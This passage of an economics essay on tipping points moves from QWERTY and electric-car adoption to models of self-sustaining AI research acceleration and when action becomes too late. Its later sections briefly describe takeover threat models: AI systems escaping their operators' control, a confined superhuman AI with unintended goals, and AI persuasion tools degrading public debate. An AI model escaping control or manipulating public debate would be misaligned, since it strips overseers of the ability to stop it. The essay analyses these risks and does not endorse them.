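The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists have argued about it for four decades. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter partly to stop its metal arms from jamming, and the Remington company began making it in 1873. In 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 of these typewriters in the United States. In the late 1880s, typing teachers developed touch typing and taught it on Remington's layout. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, which led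 more learners to choose that layout. Rival makers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the main rivals adopted QWERTY between 1895 and 1905. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

That judgement relied on the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that there was virtually no evidence of QWERTY's inferiority. Their article *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) gives the details. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and gave 18 others more practice on QWERTY. Speeds rose by 75 per cent in the Dvorak group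 and 28 per cent in the QWERTY group. But the Navy compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, while it compared only the first and last tests for the Dvorak group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. A later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

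Strong ran his own test of Dvorak's keyboard for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists who switched to it needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When he then trained them further alongside ten matched QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved faster.

The dispute mixes a claim about history with a claim about efficiency. David's historical claim is that early events decided the winner, rather than the merits of the layout. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that other keyboards competed seriously, and that typists on the rival Caligraph set speed records in the same years. But Puffert points out that they did not answer David's argument about typing schools. They suggested that rival makers could have trained typists themselves, but offered no evidence that makers did so when touch typing was new. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization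 of QWERTY*, goes further than Liebowitz and Margolis and argues that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. If he is right, the early choice of QWERTY was not much of an accident.

Whether lock-in to QWERTY is inefficient depends on how much better the alternative is. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, while the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman has estimated about 10 per cent. If retraining takes 100 hours, the least that Strong's typists needed, someone who types five hours a day would need four years to recover that time with a 2 per cent gain in speed, which saves about six minutes a day. With a 10 per cent gain, they would recover it in less than a year. Someone who types an hour a day would need more than four years even with a 10 per cent gain. QWERTY may therefore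 be a fairly harmless case of lock-in, in which most users are right to keep a slightly worse keyboard.

Liebowitz and Margolis also object on theoretical grounds that the owner of a better technology could sell it at a loss at first and recover the money later. In a case Arthur describes, A gives every buyer 10 + 0.1a and B gives 4 + 0.3b. Each buyer takes A, although B would be better for everyone after 30 sales. Discounts totalling 63 would be enough to bring the first 20 buyers to B, and after 100 sales the buyers as a group would be 390 better off than with A. B's owner could recover the discounts from that gain. The argument works if someone owns the better technology and knows that it is better, but nobody owned the idea of a railway gauge or could foresee the traffic of 1900. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for such traps in a laboratory market in 2009. They found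 no case of people staying with the inferior product, according to Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post on the dispute.

A stronger example of costly lock-in is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert reports calculations by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the small wagons, the law obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of them had been replaced. Larger wagons came only after the government nationalised both industries. Van Vleck had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier, so Liebowitz and Margolis could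 still argue that nobody had missed a profitable remedy.

### Do electric cars take off at 5 per cent?

Petrol cars may owe their position to a brief early lead. Steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power the first cars in the 1890s, and Arthur suggests that petrol pulled ahead between 1896 and 1898 because one or two designs were temporarily better.

According to a popular claim, mass adoption follows once fully electric cars pass 5 per cent of a country's new-car sales. Bloomberg journalists spread the claim in 2022 after comparing the countries that had passed that mark. In most of them, sales had then risen along similar steep curves. In Norway, the leader, the share rose from about 5 per cent in 2013 to nearly 90 per cent in 2024.

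The standard S-curve, which has no threshold, looks much the same. With k = 0.6 per year in dx/dt = kx(1 − x), the share grows by 0.6 percentage points a year at a share of 1 per cent, by almost 3 points at 5 per cent and by nearly 10 points at 20 per cent. On a chart, growth would seem to take off at around 5 per cent, although the equation is the same throughout. The comparison also used only countries that had already reached 5 per cent. Finding a threshold there would require countries that stalled or fell back at 3 or 4 per cent while otherwise similar countries at 6 or 7 per cent kept climbing.

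Subsidy cuts are a better test, because a system past its tipping point should keep moving after the push ends. Germany abruptly stopped its purchase subsidy in December 2023. The electric share of new cars fell from about 18 per cent in 2023 to under 14 per cent in 2024, then recovered to about 19 per cent in 2025. The United States ended its federal tax credit of up to 7,500 dollars at the end of September 2025, and the share dropped from roughly 10 per cent in that quarter to about 6 per cent in the next. Some of that drop came from buyers hurrying to claim the credit before it ended. Even so, both countries were well past 5 per cent, and their growth still depended on policy. Germany's recovery is compatible with persistence, but it came as European emissions rules pressed carmakers to sell more electric cars, so it doesn't show adoption continuing unaided. Norway's share also rose under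 large tax exemptions.

There may still be a threshold. If it depends on several conditions at once, as Abrams and colleagues hold, adoption would take off at different shares of sales in different countries. The share of sales is also a poor measure of persistence, because it can fall within a month, while cars already on the road last for well over a decade and complementary investments such as charging stations and battery factories remain.

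Solar power's spread reinforces itself because panels get cheaper as more are made. Their price has historically fallen by about 20 per cent each time the world's cumulative output doubled. Ten doublings at that rate bring the price down to about 11 per cent of where it began, and ending a subsidy does not bring the old price back. But solar's spread also limits itself. Panels in one region all produce most around midday, so each new one lowers the price of electricity at the hours when it can sell, unless batteries or other storage absorb the surplus. Arthur expected in 1983 that most ways of generating power would share the market for a similar reason, that their returns eventually diminish. Panels can therefore stay cheap without solar power driving out every other source.

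### Has the use of AI in firms tipped?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a national sample of firms whether they use AI. Between 17 and 20 per cent did from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, citing a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports a share of just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported a rise from 18 to 22 per cent over the eight months to July.

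Other ways of counting give higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts the Census results by firm size up to August 2026, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI. Among individuals, about 41 per cent reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

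The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed its question about firms' AI use in November 2025. It had asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions", which covers far more. The apparent doubling in adoption, from around 9 per cent of firms in the middle of 2025 to about 18 per cent at the end of the year, is therefore not good evidence of a tipping point. Allen finds that adoption on the old question grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. On the new question, the rise from 18 to 22 per cent is equivalent to about 35 per cent a year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, but they do not suggest that adoption is accelerating.

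The rise from 18 to 22 per cent also cannot show whether adoption by firms is following a straight line, an exponential curve or an S-curve. If the share keeps growing by half a point a month, it will reach about 31 per cent at the end of 2027. Exponential growth would take it to about 34 per cent, and an S-curve that ends at 100 per cent would take it to about 33. The Census figures varied by up to three points in less than five months, so it will take years to tell these paths apart, let alone to detect a critical mass.

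The surveys also record firms' expectations, which would probably be too low if adoption were running away. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. In 2023, firms overestimated, expecting adoption to grow by more than a quarter in six months when it grew by 14 per cent. This is weak evidence, since firms might correctly predict runaway adoption, but it fits steady growth better than a sudden jump.

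The overall share of firms using AI would not be enough to show that adoption had tipped. There would be evidence of feedback if firms adopted AI sooner when their customers, suppliers or competitors already used it, with the price and quality of the tools held equal. There would be evidence of a threshold if AI use stalled or fell in industries below some level of use but kept rising in similar industries just above it, much as Card and colleagues searched for breaks between census tracts. Persistence could be tested when AI became more expensive or less reliable. The change would have outlasted its cause if firms kept using AI at a price that would have deterred them from adopting it.

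How hard it is to reverse AI's spread probably depends on how firms use it. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters can cancel its subscription next month. A firm that has rewritten its software around a single supplier's model, or stopped training junior staff for work that AI now does, would find it much harder to go back. The Census survey counts both as users, because it includes any firm that used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks.

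## When would AI research sustain its own acceleration?

A company that develops AI can use it to write code, run experiments and choose methods for the next version, so better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI. A firm that uses AI to draft letters affects the next version only through the money it pays. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

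AI that improves AI research will not necessarily sustain its own acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a system gains from the ability it uses to improve itself. That return could be small. For example, an old blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, supposes that the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, so each doubling of intelligence adds a fixed amount to that speed. Intelligence at time T then grows like T log T, only slightly faster than linear growth.

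Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps its developers a little to AI that improves itself without them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the phrase and ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI can keep speeding up AI progress even if outside inputs, such as human staff and computing power, don't grow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask about a more extreme speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate this research. An intelligence explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration,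 but self-sustaining acceleration can be too slow to count as an explosion.

### The threshold

Let S stand for the quality of AI software. It doubles, for example, when a company gets the same performance from half the computing power. Let E stand for research effort. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to describe innovation in general:

dS/dt = E^λ × S^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, E^λ / S^β. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate at λ = 1 and raises it by less at lower values, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the growth rate halves each time the software becomes twice as good, if effort stays the same.

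Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the company's stock of chips stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kS for some constant k. The growth rate becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

where c = k^λ. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress speeds up without any new staff or chips. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The threshold is therefore λ/β = 1, and researchers usually write this ratio as r. A 1 per cent improvement in software adds 1 per cent to the AI workforce, which raises the pace by about λ per cent, while harder ideas lower it by about β per cent.

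Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the case where β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of S | λ = 0.8: months (running total) | λ = 1: months (running total) | λ = 1.2: months (running total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 (12) | 12 (12) | 12 (12) |
| 5th | 21 (81) | 12 (60) | 6.9 (46) |
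| 10th | 42 (242) | 12 (120) | 3.4 (70) |
| 20th | 167 (1,210) | 12 (240) | 0.9 (87) |

With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes 12 months, an endless series of doublings would take 12/(1 − 0.871), or about 93 months. Software cannot double infinitely many times, so the equation must stop describing the world by then. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and twenty of them take a century. With λ = 1, software grows exponentially at a steady rate.

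Even the loop with λ = 0.8 is self-reinforcing. If the research workforce stayed fixed while ideas got harder to find at this rate, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. With the loop, each takes only 15 per cent longer. Just above the threshold, the pace changes little for a long time. With λ = 1.02, each doubling is only 1.4 per cent shorter than the one before, so if the first takes a year, all the doublings together take about 73 years.

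The equation also assumes that each improvement immediately benefits further research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the non-profit research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord points to a neglected quantity, the time each round of improvement takes. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example with λ = 1.2, the eleventh doubling takes three months. If AI then needed three months to produce each successor, every later round would have to bring more than a doubling to keep to the curve. If each round takes a fixed time and the gain per round grows, progress is still faster than exponential, but software quality remains finite at every date. Ord concludes that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than the economists' models suggest. Companies can recover some of the lost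 time by improving a model after its main training run.

### When AI does only part of the work

AI does not yet do all the research. If a 1 per cent improvement in software raises total research effort E by only p per cent, E is proportional to S^p and the growth rate is proportional to S^(pλ−β). Acceleration is then self-sustaining only when p × λ/β > 1.

| λ/β | Value of p needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | No value is enough |
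| 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 |

In the simplest mixture of human and AI labour, p is AI's share, so it cannot exceed 1. Even full automation therefore produces acceleration only if λ/β is above 1, and Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on this. If the ratio is well above 1, AI can cross the threshold while people still do much of the work.

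The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers is a better measure of p than the share of code that AI writes, because a company that spends its money well will pay for each input according to how much it contributes. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, but writing code is only one part of research, and the part that AI took over earliest. No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes on running AI researchers. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, but outsiders cannot estimate p from this without knowing the starting share.

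The mixture also assumes that more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, but some tasks may have no substitute. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a process with two parts that each use compute, so that total efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If the two parts use equal compute at the start and AI can improve only the second, perfecting the second part halves the total compute. Efficiency doubles once, and then only progress on the first part can raise it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It can satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts.

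### When experiments run short of computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models it released. If the stock of chips is fixed, an AI workforce that grows a thousandfold still has the same number of chips for its experiments.

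How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson of Forethought, sets out the objection with a standard formula from economics:

E = (½L^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of AI labour and X is the computing power for experiments, and I weight them equally. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can contribute. With ρ = −0.2 and X fixed, the formula gives these results.

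| AI labour, compared with the start | Research effort | Effect of 1% more labour (p) | λ/β needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50% | 2 |
| 32 | 4.2 | 0.33% | 3 |
| 1,024 | 10.5 | 0.20% | 5 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 0 | No value is enough |

Davidson's figure for the last row is a speed-up of about thirty times. The threshold rises as the loop runs, so a loop with λ/β of 2.5 would accelerate at first and start to slow once AI labour had grown about eightfold. The speed-up could still be drastic with a thirtyfold ceiling, because years of progress could happen in months before the ceiling took effect.

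Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as showing that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power limits progress much less.

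In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson argues for the stricter view. His team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also needed the most computing power to find and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the three largest advances in the study, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, all came from tiny experiments. Each experiment took about an hour on a single modern chip, some ten million times less computing than a leading training run. The reply shows that a large advance can first appear in a small test, but not that small tests could have picked out the transformer from all the other ideas that looked good at that scale. AI researchers without more chips would have to identify the best ideas using small tests.

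Cunningham and colleagues raise a related problem with training itself. In their example, capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 1, raising A from 1 to 10 leaves C at 1, because the better algorithms help only in bigger runs. The example is deliberately extreme, but past algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale. This pattern may be an accident of history, since developers who expected ever more chips had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without more chips.

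Data can also run short, more in some subjects than in others. An AI system can write a program, run it and learn from the result within minutes, but in biology the test may be a laboratory experiment, which takes longer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think narrow abilities, such as coding, mathematics and the optimisation of algorithms, are more likely to accelerate in the near term than everything the economy needs. The loop depends only on the abilities that AI research uses, so it could cross its threshold while AI's effect on medicine or manufacturing kept growing slowly.

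### Estimates of λ/β

The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of different people publishing in a field and compared the growth in that number with the field's progress. Their central estimates of λ/β for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1.

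Chan and colleagues average these estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling of software take about 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Cunningham and colleagues use a slower estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or doubles about every 7.6 months. With that doubling time, the same calculation gives 29 months.

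The historical data also come from a period when companies were buying far more chips every year. Some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers may have come from the chips, in which case λ/β would be lower with the stock of chips fixed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and list reasons why the true value could be higher. For example, the estimates exclude improvements made after a model's main training. They also represent a more capable AI only as a larger number of researchers, although one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions behind the whole debate as "shakier than most people realize".

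### Has the loop reached the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, with AI doing part of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into a single score. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. They take the return to research, which plays the role of λ/β, to be about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, doubling efficiency must then double research effort, so each extra point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

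Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold increase over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent a point. On those figures, the effect of each point would have to be about four to seven times as large to reach the threshold.

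The comparison is more sensitive to the return to research than the 15 per cent figure suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counted across all stages of development, grows tenfold a year. If research effort tripled over the same year, the return would be about 2.1.

| Return to research | Basis | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Efficiency triples each year | 15% |
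| 1.4 | Average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates | 11% |
| 2.1 | Efficiency grows tenfold each year | 7% |

This is only a rough check, because the sources define efficiency and research effort differently. The staff's own estimate of 9 per cent is below the threshold in the first two rows and above it in the last. The lower survey figures are below it in all three.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first eleven or twelve points and doubled again over the last four or five, the average would be the same 9 per cent, but the loop would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa gives one reason to think that the lowest survey figures understate the effect at Anthropic. Contributors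 there merge eight times as much code a day as before, which on standard economic assumptions implies that coding tools alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a summary of the economics paper by two of its authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a rapid and extended acceleration cannot be ruled out.

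Chan and colleagues also say that AI has not yet reached the threshold and is probably approaching it, but this is not a separate finding, because they cite Cunningham and colleagues for it. They add the argument that the consequences could be large enough to prepare for now. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, the chips OpenAI already has could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the units of text that models produce) each day, and the estimate assumes that a researcher's day of work takes 50,000 to 5 million tokens. The speed of progress would depend not only on the size of this workforce but also on λ, β and the supply of experiments.

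Davidson and Daniel Eth are among the 22 authors, and they had already written a report for Forethought on whether automated research would cause a software-driven explosion. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the evidence in that report as showing that software progress does not accelerate by itself when the supply of human researchers is fixed. For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI has to do the research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats software as one of several loops in AI development that could speed up. Chips are another candidate, though new hardware needs years of manufacturing and construction. Davidson's expectations for the software loop are at the high end. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* reports interview-based estimates that automation could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20, while Davidson suggests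 that capabilities might rise a thousandfold in a single year. Other specialists doubt that an explosion would happen, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that AI researchers remain divided on whether one is possible.

### Would the change persist?

The research loop clearly meets the first criterion for a tipping point, feedback. It also has a threshold, p × λ/β = 1, though nobody knows how close today's systems are to it. Persistence, the third criterion, is harder to establish.

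If AI progress stopped, the software a company had already developed would stay as good as it was, but the pace of progress depends on a continuing supply of electricity, chips and money, and on someone's decision to keep going. Chan and colleagues accept that λ/β must eventually fall below 1, since AI progress will run into physical limits. They also propose that governments prepare to limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period and to pause particular research workloads in data centres. These measures would make sense only if people could still stop the loop after it had started. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that AI systems might escape their operators' control, in which case stopping the loop would no longer be a simple decision.

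Political resistance may also slow the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

In the simple model, however, a smaller supply of chips slows the loop without ending the acceleration. If a company with λ = 1.2 and β = 1 lost half of its chips, a doubling that would have taken 6 months would take almost 14. Each later doubling would again take 13 per cent less time than the one before, because λ/β would still be 1.2. If experiments are the bottleneck, progress may not recover so easily. Whether the acceleration would last therefore depends on which model is right and on whether anyone is willing and able to stop it. If the loop ended by itself after a growth spurt, it would be an important transition but not a tipping point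 under Abrams and colleagues' definition.

### A single doubling of pace

A company's pace of progress could double without the loop having crossed its threshold. AI could, for instance, double the effective effort of every researcher once and then improve research no further. With λ and β both equal to 1, the growth rate is proportional to E/S, so the pace doubles on the day the tool arrives. If staff and chips are fixed, the pace returns to its old level once the software has doubled in quality. If the company's inputs keep tripling every year, as they have recently, the pace falls more slowly and is still 20 per cent above its old level a year later.

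Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe one way such a boost can arise. They compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. The harvest speeds up while low apples remain, but picking them does not make the robot taller. For the loop to sustain itself, the improvements AI finds must enable it to find the next ones, soon enough to make up for the search getting harder. Ord's definition of an intelligence explosion, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also includes weaker outcomes, in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor or the gains quickly fizzle out.

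More spending can raise the pace without any help from AI. If λ and β again equal 1, the pace is nearly half again as fast when research effort grows sixfold in a year instead of threefold. Since the leading companies have been increasing their staff and chips two- to threefold a year or more, any measured acceleration has to be compared with what they spent.

Above the threshold, the pace keeps doubling, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the example with λ = 1.2 and a first software doubling of 12 months, the pace doubles after 46 months, then after another 23, then after another 12. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, the first doubling of pace takes nine and a half months and the next less than five. If the second doubling came faster than the first in a company whose staff and chips had not grown, that would be much better evidence of self-sustaining acceleration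 than the first alone, although a long growth spurt could produce the same pattern for a while. Outsiders cannot currently check for this. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and they found almost no data on the last. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures to the government and to outside auditors.

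## When does it become too late to act?

A government that wanted to stop a self-sustaining loop in AI research would need to know the last date on which action could still change the outcome. That date may differ from both the date the loop crosses its threshold and the date its effects become visible. People often treat these three dates as one, though they can fall in almost any order.

In Arthur's market for two competing technologies, the market crosses the threshold before the effects become visible. After A gains its decisive lead of 21 sales, a subsidy of 0.5 for each buyer of B would still reopen the race until the lead reached 26, and a subsidy of 1 would do so until the lead reached 31. A's market share may be barely above half at that point, so someone watching market shares would notice nothing unusual.

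The last date for action comes first when the response is slow. Suppose that a forest can survive for ten years above the temperature that would eventually kill it, and that cuts in emissions take thirty years to bring the temperature back down. The last date to start cutting is then twenty years before the forest crosses its threshold, when the trees may still look healthy. As a rough sum:

last date to start = date of crossing + time the system can stay past the threshold − time the response takes

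Effects can also appear before the threshold, because people act on what they expect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people may stop training for a job they expect AI to take over, years before AI can do it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause a sudden break in social life, whether or not the technology arrives.

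### How far past a threshold, and for how long

The mathematics of overshoot shows how long a system can stay past its threshold without tipping. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, studied conditions that rise past a threshold, peak and fall back. The system avoids tipping if

d × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is how far conditions peak above the threshold and t is the time they spend above it. The constant d depends on the system. Researchers can estimate it from how fast the system recovers from small disturbances just before the threshold, by squaring the recovery rate and dividing by the remaining distance. The rule holds when conditions change slowly compared with the system itself.

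For the two-state equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, d is about 6.9, so R × t² must stay below about 2.3. If r peaks 0.0025 above the threshold, it can stay above for about 30 units of time. Going four times as far past the threshold halves the time available to turn back, so a peak of 0.01 allows about 15 units and a peak of 0.04 fewer than 8.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. The monsoon shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. The region reflects about 47% of sunlight today, and the model's threshold is about 53%.

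| Peak above the threshold (R) | Time above it (t, model units) | R × t² | Monsoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.6 | Recovers |
| 0.02 | 11 | 2.4 | Recovers |
| 0.027 | 12.7 | 4.4 | On the boundary |
| 0.03 | 13.3 | 5.3 | Shuts down |

In *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in a Changing Climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of how far warming exceeds a threshold and how long it stays above it. They used a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation and assumed a threshold of 4 °C of global warming. In one run, warming peaked 1 °C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. The current fell from 9 to 2 million cubic metres of water a second and stayed there. In the other, warming peaked 2 °C above the threshold but settled in about 1,150 years, and the current weakened sharply and then recovered. The weakening in that second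 run was therefore visible while there was still time to reverse it.

Fast systems allow much less time. In the same study, the modelled Amazon forest and monsoon could survive an overshoot for only years or decades, while the modelled ice cap and ocean circulation could survive one for centuries. The researchers conclude that for slow systems the point of no return lies beyond the threshold, at a distance that depends on how slow the system is, how fast people can reduce warming and the level at which warming settles. The models are very simple and their thresholds are assumed. The study also treats each system separately, although one system's collapse could push another towards its threshold.

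Random shocks can tip a system before conditions reach the threshold, which makes the boundary even less clear. For systems subject to shocks, Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber therefore calculate the probability of tipping for each overshoot instead of a safe limit.

No one has measured an equivalent of d for AI research, and the two-state model may not describe it. But the equation that Chan and colleagues use shows how much a slow response could matter. With their values, software progress would be about 2.7 times as fast 12 months after full automation, and about 19 times as fast after 18 months. If a government needed a year to agree on a limit and enforce it, starting six months after full automation instead of immediately would mean the limit took effect when progress was about seven times as fast. Training time and a shortage of chips would probably keep the real figures lower.

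### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, applied the idea of a last date for action to AI. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he proposed that people who planned their careers around the year in which AI might take over the world should plan instead around the point of no return, the day on which people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. He thought this might come years before the world economy doubles within a four-year period or anyone deploys a superhuman system.

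Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the point of no return could come early. In the first, a company keeps a superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and rival developers will release their own too soon for anyone to convince them of the danger. In the second, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow development. In the third, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that governments and AI projects no longer take warnings seriously.

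Kokotajlo's starting claim, that planners should care about the last date for useful action rather than the event itself, is hard to dispute. But that date depends on who is acting and with what means. In Arthur's market, a subsidy of 1 works for longer than a subsidy of 0.5, and a government that can restrict the supply of chips may have options long after a campaign group has run out of them. Kokotajlo defines his date for "we AI risk reducers", a much smaller group than everyone who could act.

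He also claims that the last date for action can come years before the visible event. The forest example shows that this is possible when a response takes a long time. Economic growth may be an especially late signal. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance of less than three years and a 50 per cent chance of less than ten. If that is roughly right, someone waiting for economic statistics could be a decade late. The last date for action might still fall after the systems become capable, during the years in which they spread.

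The three examples need the most support, because in each one people's options stay closed only under a further condition. In the confined AI example, rivals must be close behind. If the leading company were two years ahead instead of two months, there might be time to persuade others or develop defences. In the example of AI in the economy, the money from AI must create more opposition to limits than the harm from AI creates support for them. Local opposition has already stopped some American data centre projects, so some pressure favours limits. In the persuasion example, the tools must favour those who want to block action. Kokotajlo supposes that richer factions would have better tools, but he does not explain why people could never rebuild a working public debate.

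The examples therefore show that a point of no return could come early, but not how likely that is. Kokotajlo still treats the outcome as open. Lawfare describes his more recent proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a policy pathway for delaying superintelligence.

### Lock-in through advanced AI

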